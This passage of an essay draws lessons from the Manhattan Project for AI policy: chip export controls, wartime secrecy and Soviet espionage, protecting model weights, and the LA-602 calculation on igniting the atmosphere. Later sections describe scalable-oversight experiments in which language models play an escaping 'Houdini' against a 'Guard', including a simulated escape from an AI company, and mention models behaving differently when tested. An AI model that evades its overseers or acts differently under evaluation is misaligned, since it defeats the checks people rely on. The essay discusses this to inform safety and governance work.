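American export controls on AI chips are the closest modern equivalent to the wartime denial of materials. Developers train frontier models on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia and manufactured in Taiwan. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips and the equipment for making them. The Netherlands blocks exports to China of the most advanced chip-printing machines, which only the Dutch company ASML can make.

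An embargo on chips has two advantages over one on uranium. Only a handful of companies can make the best chips, whereas uranium ore is found in many countries. Chips also fall far behind new models within a few years, so a country under embargo has to keep finding new ones, while uranium stays useful for decades.

But a Chinese company has many ways around chip controls. It can buy older or weaker chips legally, smuggle in better ones, rent computing time in a third country or use chips made in China. Aschenbrenner, who wants America to win, doubted in 2024 that the controls would keep China out of the race. He estimated that Huawei's best AI chip gave only two to three times less performance for the money than Nvidia's equivalent. A determined government could pay the difference if its factories could make enough chips, which he left as an open question. He also thought that better algorithms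 accounted for at least half of progress in AI, and algorithms can be stolen without any chips. A country that stole a finished model would skip the training and need only enough chips to run it.

Embargoes can also push the target to build its own supply. The Soviet Union began building heavy-water plants in 1943, once it realised what heavy water was for, and China has spent heavily on its own chip industry since the export controls began. Supporters of selling chips to China argue that developers there will have less reason to build that industry if they rely on American chips. Such reliance would give Washington some influence over them, but only if it were prepared to cut them off later.

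American policy has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules, and in July it reversed itself. That December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case. Chinese officials, meanwhile, pressed companies to buy domestic chips. Dubach reviewed the record in May and found that the controls had loosened overall. The restrictions on the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted longer, and they probably matter more because they hold back every Chinese chip designer.

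Anthropic wants tighter controls. In the worse of two scenarios it published for 2028, China matches or even overtakes the United States with the help of American computing power. The company would gain commercially if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips, so its forecast deserves the same caution as Compton's memo. But it has a good case for consistency, because by starting and then relaxing an embargo, the United States has given China both a reason to build its own chips and a supply of American ones to use in the meantime.

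To delay China, controls need to cover the quickest alternatives together. A ban on selling chips does little if a Chinese company can rent the same chips in Malaysia, and blocking both does little if spies can copy a finished model from a laboratory in California. The United States would do best to protect model weights first, since stealing them is the fastest route and better security provokes nobody. It should then maintain its controls on chip-making machines, which have the fewest substitutes. Even a well-designed embargo would probably delay China by a few years at most, so the United States needs to decide how it will use that time.

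## Military secrecy and Soviet espionage

The Allies tried to deny their rivals information as well as materials. The United States kept its bomb project from the public and most of its own officials until August 1945, and Germany and Japan seem to have learned little about it. The Soviet Union, a wartime ally, learned most of what it needed to build a bomb. Even so, the secrecy continued after the war, and much of it is still required by law.

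### From self-censorship to the Army

Wellerstein told Grace that nuclear secrecy grew in four stages between 1939 and 1943. It began as self-censorship, when Szilárd persuaded individual physicists to withhold papers. Breit's committee then extended it to the whole profession by screening papers for the journals. It became government secrecy under Bush's civilian agencies, and from 1942 the Army turned it into military secrecy.

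Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces the strictest rule, compartmentalisation, to civilians, though people often blame the Army for it. Under this rule, each worker learns only what the job requires. In 1940 many officers doubted that professors could keep secrets, so the members of Bush's National Defense Research Committee took an oath of allegiance, made their chief investigators sign secrecy pledges and adopted compartmentalisation. The committee's secretary later thought such rigid compartments had been unnecessary but had probably made the armed services more willing to share secrets.

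Groves applied the rule to factories and laboratories across the country. At Los Alamos, according to Bernstein, the colour of a badge showed what its wearer was allowed to know. Guards with yellow badges could enter the technical area but were not allowed to learn anything classified. Clerks with blue badges could see names and schedules, and technicians with red badges could know a good deal about their own tasks. Scientists with white badges could learn technical secrets as they needed them. Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium for all the white-badge holders, so that people working on one part of the bomb could hear about problems with the rest.

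Sharing information between sites was harder. Quist says compartmentalization caused a significant delay and mentions an alleged near-accident at the Oak Ridge plant that separated uranium with magnets. In a similar story that the physicist Richard Feynman later told, the staff at Oak Ridge knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. Nobody had told them that a far smaller amount can start a chain reaction when dissolved in water, because water slows neutrons, and they were storing uranium solutions in large tanks. A visitor from Los Alamos noticed the danger, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the physics.

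### What the Soviet Union learned

Soviet intelligence built networks abroad before the war, often among people who admired communism. A former student estimated that about a quarter of the 600 members of Cambridge University's Socialist Society belonged to communist cells. Ord writes that recruiters did better by appealing to the good of the world than by offering money, which often disgusted the spies. The United States was openly sending its Soviet ally goods and industrial information under a programme called Lend-Lease. Soviet officials called stolen papers "Super Lend-Lease" and flew them out from the same airfield as the Lend-Lease shipments.

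| Spy | Position | What he passed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister | A summary of the MAUD report | September 1941 |
| Klaus Fuchs | German physicist on the British team, at Los Alamos from 1944 | British research, then a detailed design of the implosion bomb | From the early 1940s to 1945 |
| Theodore Hall | American physicist at Los Alamos | A description of implosion and of how to purify plutonium | October 1944 |
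| George Koval | Radiation officer at Oak Ridge | Details of the initiator, which starts the chain reaction | Probably 1945 |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada | Documents and samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233 | By 1945 |
| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | Details of the shaped explosives and the initiator | September 1945 |

Fuchs was probably also the source of two facts that reached Moscow in March 1943: a reactor could run on natural uranium, and it would make plutonium for a bomb.

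The dates, which Ord takes from Rhodes, are rough and do not all agree. Ord writes that Hall described implosion in October 1944 but that the Soviets first learned of it in March 1945. He says the detailed design came from Fuchs in October 1945, but according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, that was when a plan of the bomb went to Lavrenti Beria, the security chief who ran the Soviet programme. Fuchs confessed that in June 1945, before the first test, he had described the bomb to his courier.

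Kurchatov noted in 1944 that his latest batch of documents from spies came to about 3,000 pages. He could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and let them do the work themselves, according to a Carnegie Corporation (1995) article on David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. This used up some of the time the spies had saved, but it also protected the project against mistakes and deliberate falsehoods in the documents.

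Spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, by the usual estimate. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave that figure in 1950 for Fuchs alone, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a New Zealand newspaper report. Rhodes estimates two years for all the spying. Accounts differ on which secrets mattered. Ord attributes the time saved mainly to early news of plutonium, which the Soviets would otherwise not have had until August 1945. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) attributes Rhodes's two years to details about implosion and reactors.

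Soviet physicists could not have used all 29 months between March 1943 and August 1945. Kurchatov's programme was still small in 1943, and a shortage of ore was holding it back as late as 1945. Hearing about plutonium early helped him plan but did not get him any ore. The design of the implosion bomb may have saved more time, because his team could work from it while others built the reactors, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. It therefore seems more plausible that espionage saved one year than two, though nobody can measure this.

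### What the Americans gave away by hiding it

Some information reached the Soviet Union without spies. According to Ord, Soviet physicists had noticed the missing names in American journals by 1940. In the best-known case, early in 1942, Georgi Flerov, a young physicist in the Soviet air force, looked for recent American work on fission, found none, and concluded that the work had become secret. He wrote to Stalin that April to urge a Soviet programme. Ord doubts that the United States could realistically have avoided this. Printing harmless papers under the missing names might have helped, but it would have taken time from people who had little to spare.

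Information also got out through the Smyth Report, the official history that Henry Smyth wrote for Groves. The government released about 1,000 copies on 12 August 1945. Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, explains that the report was meant to show project staff and journalists what they could discuss. Officials judged that they could not hide the basic science or the outlines of the huge factories, so Smyth described those. He left out implosion and said very little about the chemistry of plutonium.

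That first edition had a sentence about "poisoning" in the Hanford reactors. Some fission products absorb neutrons, and one of them, a form of xenon, had stopped the first large reactor there soon after it started. Someone removed the sentence before Princeton University Press published its edition in September. According to Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, the physicist Arnold Kramish checked the Russian translation in 1948 and found the missing sentence there word for word, although the translators said they had worked mainly from the Princeton edition.

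Ord concludes that the deletion alerted the Soviets to the importance of poisoning. This is possible, but Kramish's evidence shows only that they had read more than one edition closely. A reader of the blog found the deleted sentence in the 1945 British edition and in a 1947 American government reprint, so officials were still printing it after the censors had removed it.

Scientists outside the project could also work out what Smyth had omitted. In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists and chemists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, tried to reconstruct it from his report and papers published before the war. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the textbook they wrote, one chapter of which suggested setting off a bomb by compressing its core with "a spherically symmetrical implosion". The head of the project's Declassification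 Office accused them of having seen secret reports, citing their use of the word "implosion", and they replied that it was in the dictionary.

Norris Bradbury, the new director of Los Alamos, saw that asking the authors to remove that one passage would confirm that they had guessed correctly, so he advised the government to make no comment. Groves insisted on the cut, and the authors agreed. The government kept implosion secret until 1951, two years after the Soviet Union tested an implosion bomb.

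The Americans' most important secret was that a bomb could be built at all. A government deciding whether to pay for a bomb programme loses its money if the programme fails. If the programme costs $C$, success is worth $V$ and the probability of success is $p$, the programme is worth funding only if

$$p > \frac{C}{V}$$

A government that values a bomb at three times its cost should go ahead only if it thinks success is more than one-third likely. Before August 1945 Soviet leaders had thousands of pages from their spies but felt no urgency, which a KGB officer blamed on Beria's doubts. Hiroshima showed that a bomb could work and raised its value, $V$, because a rival now had one. Stalin immediately authorised a crash programme, according to The New York Review of Books, and told Kurchatov he could have anything he asked for.

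### How temporary rules became law

When the war ended, many of the people who had set up the secrecy wanted to end most of it. In September 1945 Bush told Truman that the secret was mainly how to build the bombs and run the factories. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that would have left basic science free and restricted only the technology. Congress found the two hard to separate. One witness testified that basic knowledge and practical know-how were mixed "in indescribable confusion".

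In February 1946, newspapers reported that Soviet spies in Canada and the United States had sought atomic secrets. Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013) dates the secrecy clause in McMahon's bill to April, when the bill was in committee. The clause created a category called "restricted data", which took in any information on how to make or use atomic weapons, how to produce the uranium-235 or plutonium for them, and how to get power from those materials. The bill became law on 1 August, with penalties up to death for misusing such data.

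Lawyers call restricted data "born classified" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, without any official having to classify it. Wellerstein, quoted in Physics World, points out that the law could apply to information no matter who created it or where. On that reading, the Pennsylvania group could have broken the law with its own ideas.

Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book, says the category might never have existed if Groves had not leaked the spy story to the press. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, say only that Groves may have been the source, and they also name the FBI and the Justice Department as candidates. Congress also had its own reasons to pass a special law, including doubts about whether the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough. Some such law was likely even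 without the leak, though the leak may have determined how severe it was.

The law then lasted partly because it had no expiry date. Information stayed secret unless an official decided it was safe to release, and that official could be blamed if the decision was wrong. Secrecy also suited the people in charge. Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, said in 1950 that nobody could set up another Manhattan Project in peacetime because it would lack the secrecy that was "essential to avoid interference".

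### What secrecy did to policy

Secrecy hindered technical work during the war because it helped errors about graphite and fast neutrons go uncorrected, in Germany as well as among the Allies. The damage to policy lasted longer. Groves told Truman and others that the American monopoly would be long, perhaps up to twenty years. Bush, Conant and Szilárd thought that the Soviet Union could find good ore and build a bomb much sooner, and the monopoly in fact lasted four years. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how the secrecy rules stifled these critics, while Groves won arguments by pointing out what his opponents did not know.

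Even the military planned without basic information. In January 1946 a staff committee picked 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed that the air force would need 98 atomic bombs, plus 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven bombs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that Groves was withholding intelligence from them.

The public knew even less. In polls from September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought other countries would soon have it anyway. By October 1947, about 60% believed the Soviet Union was already making bombs in quantity. They overestimated Soviet progress about as badly as Groves underestimated it.

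### How long a lead lasts

Ord concludes from Soviet espionage at Los Alamos that researchers have to work on AI safety at the same time as on capability. Some people have suggested making AI more powerful first and working on safety just before it reaches general intelligence. Ord argues that even a group with security as good as that of Los Alamos would leak its key ideas to rivals within roughly two months to two years. The rivals would then be just behind, and the group would have almost no time to spend on safety.

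His dates fit that range fairly well. The summary of the MAUD report reached Moscow about two months after the British finished it. Three months after Fermi's reactor ran on natural uranium, the Soviets heard that a reactor could do so. News of plutonium took about two years to reach them.

But a rival that has the idea for a weapon still has to build it. The Soviets had the design of the Nagasaki bomb by October 1945 but needed almost four more years to test one, because they had to find uranium ore and build reactors. Britain is an even clearer case, because its scientists had helped design the bomb at Los Alamos and it still did not test its own until 1952.

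Whether AI follows this pattern depends on what leaks. A company that steals a training method still needs chips, data and skilled engineers, which puts it in a position like Britain's in 1945. A thief who steals a model's weights can skip the training. Ord's range may therefore be too pessimistic if only the method is stolen and too optimistic if the weights are.

Ord raises the main objection, that only the Soviet Union spied so well. It had invested heavily in spy networks, its recruits believed in its cause, and they were helping an ally. He grants that the objection has some merit but still expects spying to work, and suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers as communism once did. Hackers can also attack a company from another continent without recruiting anyone. Engineers can legally take their general know-how to a new job, while a Los Alamos physicist could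 not legally have taken his to Moscow.

His advice does not depend much on espionage. Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months, so no American company has years to spare, even if nobody is spying on it. The best reason to delay some safety work is that certain problems may appear only in the most capable models. That makes a lead valuable, but it does not justify delaying the rest of the work.

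### Protecting AI models

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, is the usual starting point on protecting AI models from theft. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including hacking, bribery and breaking into buildings. They defined five levels of security for five kinds of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states pursuing a top priority. They judged that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. In the nearer term, they advised companies to keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, watch for disloyal staff and hire outsiders to attempt a theft.

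Model weights are harder to steal because they are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about four and a half hours over a line that carries one gigabit a second, but copying would take more than five years if only one gigabyte a day could leave the machines. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data in May 2025, as part of stricter security for its Claude Opus 4 model. But it did not claim that these measures would stop a sophisticated insider or a state that singled the company out, and the Soviet Union singled out Los Alamos and used insiders there.

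OpenAI has also compartmentalized some of its work. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had adopted "information tenting", which allowed staff to discuss a project only with colleagues who had been let into it. OpenAI had used the system while developing o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The secrecy kept this method exclusive only briefly. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and hid the model's reasoning from users, but everyone could see that the method worked. DeepSeek published a comparable model four months later.

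Governments have done less. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May. A California law passed that September requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but does not require a particular level of security.

The known losses mostly involve something other than the stolen weights of a leading company's best model:

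- In 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.
- In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of its designs. The company did not tell the public, and The New York Times reported the breach more than a year later.
- In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a version of an older model from that French company.
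- In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had pasted material from internal files into a notes application and uploaded it to his own account.

Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in, by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this accusation, but the method is well known and cheap. Guarding the weights does not prevent distillation because the rival, like the Pennsylvania group, works from what the owner has chosen to release.

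Secrecy also leaves outside evaluators in something like the position of the Joint Chiefs in 1946. An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model does not know what the developer trained it on or what stronger models the developer uses internally. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, got better access for its August 2025 report on GPT-5, including the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions about its training. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had the right to approve the report before METR published it. Readers cannot tell whether they asked for anything unreasonable.

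### A narrower kind of secrecy

Bush's letter to Truman suggests a better approach to secrecy. He wanted to protect the construction of the bomb and the manufacturing processes, and to share the science. For AI, the list of secrets would be short: the weights of the strongest models, the few training methods that rivals have not worked out, and instructions that would help someone build a weapon. Test results, accidents and evidence that a model misbehaves should stay off the list, because other developers and governments need them. A short list is also easier to guard, since a company can put a handful of systems behind strict controls but not every conversation in its offices.

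Each secret should have an expiry date, as a publication agreement should. The government kept implosion secret for two years after the Soviet test, though by then secrecy could hinder only Americans and countries other than the Soviet Union. A company or agency could release a training method after 18 months, or as soon as a rival publishes something equivalent, unless someone makes a case for keeping it secret longer. Dangerous biological details would need longer terms, and model weights might never be safe to release.

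Finally, people who do not answer to the project's managers should see the secrets. Evaluators could work inside a company, as Amodei has proposed, barred from revealing its methods but free to publish their conclusions without its approval. A few more people could then leak, but Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all worked for the project, so keeping reviewers out would not have stopped them. The danger at Oak Ridge was discovered only when a physicist from another site saw the tanks, and no independent reviewer checked the project's calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

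## Checking that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a few physicists planning the American bomb considered whether it might set fire to the air or the sea and kill everyone on Earth. They correctly concluded that it could not. Ord praises them for checking but doubts that they managed the risk well, because so few people did the checking, they did it in secret, and they all worked on the bomb.

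### Teller's question

Edward Teller raised the danger at a meeting in Berkeley. He was studying fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy, as they do in the sun. Nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged, so they fuse only when they collide very fast, which in practice requires a very hot gas. Teller hoped that the heat of a fission bomb could make deuterium fuse, which is the idea behind the hydrogen bomb. He realised that the same heat might fuse nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the ocean. If that fusion heated the surroundings enough to make them fuse too, the burning would spread around the world.

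*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, thought a bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer still took a train east to discuss the possibility with Arthur Compton at a holiday house in Michigan. Compton recalled thinking it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

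According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the two men were too worried about a German bomb to stop the project, so they continued while trying to quantify the risk. Only a test could ignite the air, and the first test was three years away, so continuing was less reckless than it sounds.

### Why the air does not burn

Air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei break up more easily than those of oxygen. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the outcome that releases the most energy is a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus:

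$$^{14}\text{N} + {}^{14}\text{N} \rightarrow {}^{24}\text{Mg} + {}^{4}\text{He} + 17.7\ \text{MeV}$$

The fast helium nucleus collides with other nuclei and heats the gas. Some of the heat passes to electrons, which then give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy out of the hot region. The burning can spread only if fusion heats the gas faster than radiation cools it.

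Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller worked this out in a secret report of August 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually called LA-602 after its Los Alamos number. They defined a safety factor:

$$S = \frac{\text{rate of energy loss}}{\text{rate of energy gain from fusion}}$$

Burning can sustain itself only where $S$ is below 1. When they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the most dangerous plausible value. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch, and that all the energy from fusion stays where it was released. Even with these assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

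The safety factor fell as the gas got hotter, reaching a low of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, a temperature of about 116 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of air heated by a bomb at a few million degrees, more than ten thousand times lower.

A bomb would also have to heat enough air. The report put the necessary volume at more than 1,000 cubic metres. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus carries about 15 MeV on average, so heating just the nuclei in that much air would take the energy of nearly 30 million tons of TNT. The Trinity test of July 1945 released the equivalent of about 20,000 tons. Hydrogen bombs later reached tens of millions of tons, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had already found a second safety margin that applied to bombs of that size. In a region that large, escaping X-rays collide with hot electrons and carry off even more energy.

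Later work made the conclusion firmer. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse, and physicists there found that they fuse less often than LA-602 had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists, said that for security reasons nobody told them directly what the measurements were for. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, redid the theory in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* and concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a detonation "under any circumstances". By their calculations, igniting an ocean would take twenty times as much deuterium as real oceans contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever tested.

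### What the physicists knew before Trinity

All of this evidence came after the first test. Accounts differ on how sure the physicists were beforehand. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* cites a 1991 interview in which Bethe said they already knew that igniting the atmosphere was impossible. Wiescher and Langanke write that nobody had measured the relevant fusion rates, so the physicists could not rule it out.

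Teller's words support the second view. In October 1945 he assured Fermi that a hydrogen bomb could not ignite the air, but added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the conclusions had then depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was trying to make the hydrogen bomb sound safe, so he may have exaggerated the earlier doubt. But LA-602, which he wrote for other scientists, also ends cautiously. It allows a "distant possibility" that a more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

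Bethe was probably right that a bomb as small as the Trinity device was very far from being able to ignite the atmosphere. People at the test mostly joked about the danger, and Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico. But when the flash lasted longer than James Conant expected, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

### Three in a million

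In a 1959 article, the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had turned out to be above about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Popular accounts often take the figure from her article but present his limit as the chance the scientists calculated.

They also changed the number. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call the story apocryphal and give the figure as 3 in 100,000, which is ten times the original. The Guardian, reporting on their work, gave it as one in three million, which is one-ninth of the original.

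There is no good evidence that anyone calculated a probability. The safety factor in LA-602 is a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, and nobody could turn a ratio of 1.6 into odds without judging how wrong its inputs might be. That would have meant estimating, for example, the chance that nitrogen fuses much more readily than the report pessimistically assumed. No known document from the project makes such an estimate. Compton may have been remembering an informal judgement, or Buck may have misunderstood him.

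Even as a limit, three in a million needs more defence than Compton is known to have given. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing all of them means about 7,000 expected deaths, before counting anyone born later. A government at war might accept that to keep Hitler from having the only bomb. But Germany had surrendered by July 1945, so the same risk would have been much harder to justify.

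### Who checked the answer

Ord thinks some scientific teams would have dismissed Teller's worry, but this team had top scientists work on it, and their calculations convinced Teller himself. However, wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the calculations, and Ord remarks that a typical academic paper gets more outside review. The scientists also believed a bomb would greatly help their country, which gave them a reason to want a reassuring answer.

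He suggests two improvements that would have kept the bomb secret. A "red team" could have made the strongest possible case against going ahead, including the argument that even a tiny remaining risk was too much. A separate team of atomic scientists could have analysed the problem without seeing the first team's reasoning. Both seem practical because the Chicago laboratory had excellent theorists, such as Eugene Wigner, who already knew about the bomb.

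These measures would still have left the decision to the scientists, and Ord questions whether a handful of them, or even one country, should have made it for everyone. Daniel Ellsberg writes in *The Doomsday Machine* that he knows of no evidence that the scientists told any civilian official about the danger. Hitler did hear of a similar danger. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled asking Heisenberg whether a fission chain reaction might continue without limit. Heisenberg gave no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was not pleased but sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

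The first known challenge from outside the weapons laboratories came in March 1946, before an underwater test at Bikini Atoll. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, wrote to Bethe that a bomb might ignite the water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but thought any argument for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. Officials passed his letter to Groves. The letter may have prompted the report LA-602, though nobody has shown this. The report is dated 14 August, 20 days after the underwater test on 25 July.

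Secrecy may have made LA-602 more candid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, found the secret report franker about its remaining doubts than a public review of a particle collider at Brookhaven, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. He concluded that a government gets an honest assessment of such a danger only if the project is classified and the public cannot read the report for fifty years. One reader, commenting under *History is always for someone and for some purpose*, offered the simpler explanation that the bomb's designers could admit doubts because the military would pay for their work anyway, while the collider's supporters could lose their funding. Another pointed out that a secret assessment cannot help a society decide which risks to take. These replies seem stronger than Yudkowsky's argument, because a government can protect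 reviewers' funding without hiding what they find.

### Castle Bravo

Ord's best reason for not trusting the wartime calculation too much is a later mistake at the same laboratory, Los Alamos. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb, at Bikini. The laboratory had predicted a yield of 5 megatons (5 million tons of TNT). The bomb released about three times that, or roughly a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

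The main fuel was lithium, which has two common isotopes. A neutron that hits lithium-6 produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers assumed that lithium-7 would do nothing useful and removed much of it. But a fast enough neutron can also break up lithium-7, which produces tritium and releases another neutron. Ord writes that lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6. He calls the result "a minor international incident", which is too mild, because fallout made Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, and one of the crew died.

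To catch this error, someone had to question the belief that lithium-7 was inert and measure what fast neutrons do to it. Checking the arithmetic would not have caught it, and a second team that held the same belief would have missed it too.

Ord argues that a calculation on which humanity's survival depends should have less than a 1% chance of a major error, and that Castle Bravo makes it hard to claim this for the 1942 calculation. The scientists in 1954 had worked on their problem for longer and knew more about fusion. But one failure does not give an error rate, since Los Alamos predicted the yields of many bombs. LA-602 was also more cautious than the Castle Bravo prediction, which was a best estimate, and a best estimate can easily be too low. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately leaned towards overestimating the danger at every step.

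However, pessimistic numbers do not protect against a reaction that nobody has thought of. LA-602 also left out a reaction, though not one that could have ignited the air. Wiescher and Langanke note that neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14, and that weapons tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere by the 1960s.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

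A calculated risk holds only if the calculation is sound. Ord and two colleagues examined this problem in 2010, and the basic point takes one line. If $f$ is the probability that the argument contains a serious flaw, $c$ is the risk it calculates, and $r$ is the real risk if it is flawed, then

$$\text{overall risk} = (1-f)\,c + f\,r$$

Suppose that a team calculates a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and that an argument of this kind has a serious flaw one time in a thousand. The overall risk then depends mostly on $r$:

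| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 500,000 |

In the first row, the overall risk is a hundred times what the team calculated. Even if the team refined its calculation until the result was one in a billion, the overall risk would hardly change, so the team would do better to look for flaws.

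A second team helps most if it makes different mistakes. If each team's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both arguments are flawed is 1 in a million. But if one flaw in ten comes from a belief that both teams share, as the belief about lithium-7 might have been, the chance that both are flawed rises to about 1 in 10,000.

### A "Compton constant" for AI

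Engels, Baek and colleagues, including the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, propose that AI developers estimate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system, which they call the Compton constant. Tegmark told The Guardian in May 2025 that companies had to calculate the percentage, and that it was not enough to say they felt good about the risk.

The paper tries out one way to do this. Many people hope that trusted, weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. To measure how well this works, the team had language models compete in four games. One player, the "Houdini", tries to escape oversight, and the other, the "Guard", tries to prevent it. In one game a villager has to find a hidden killer by talking to the other players, and in another a judge has to pick the truth from a debate. In the third, the Guard looks for a harmful flaw that the Houdini has hidden in a program. The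 last simulates an escape from an AI company.

The researchers rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. People could oversee a much stronger model through a chain of smaller steps, in which each model that passes inspection becomes the Guard for a slightly stronger one. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. The team calculated the number of steps that gives the best overall chance of success. When the strongest model was 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability, the chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in the debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three.

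Even the debate game has a failure rate of 48%. For comparison, the paper cites American safety standards of fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core.

These games are crude, as the researchers admit. A model that acts out an escape may be unable to carry one out, and the hidden flaws were simpler than real attacks. But doubt about the method weakens a high estimate much less than a low one. Even if there is a 50% chance that the debate game is useless as a guide to reality, the risk would still be at least 24%. If the same method had given one in a million, that doubt would have made the estimate nearly worthless. A high Compton constant is therefore a stronger reason to stop than a low one is to continue.

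Tegmark hopes that several companies will agree on a figure and that this will build support for common rules. Their agreement would be little evidence that the figure is right if they all used the same games and assumptions. Each company should give its rivals, or a public institute, enough access to make an estimate by a different method. Anthropic and OpenAI did something like this on a small scale in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models.

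### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. LA-602 resembles one because it makes a clear claim, uses pessimistic values and states where its argument is weak. Its greatest fault as a safety case is that it was written a year after the Trinity test.

AI developers are now trying to write safety cases for training as well as for release. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026, but the work is unfinished. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) discusses arguments that rely on AI control, meaning measures that should prevent harm even if a model is trying to get round them. Researchers have published a structure for such an argument, but nobody has yet demonstrated a complete one. A company also can't tell from the control measures themselves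 when the risk from automated AI research has become too high to continue.

The physicists also had an easier subject than AI researchers do. Nitrogen nuclei behave the same way in an accelerator as in a fireball, whereas an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. Radiation limits how hot burning air can get, but no known law similarly limits what a model can learn in training.

However good a developer's safety case is, it becomes an independent check only if outside reviewers receive it and the evidence behind it before training starts, and can reject it. The safety case should also state in advance which results would stop the run, because people who have already worked on a model for months will find it easier to explain away a bad result.

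### Evaluators inside the companies

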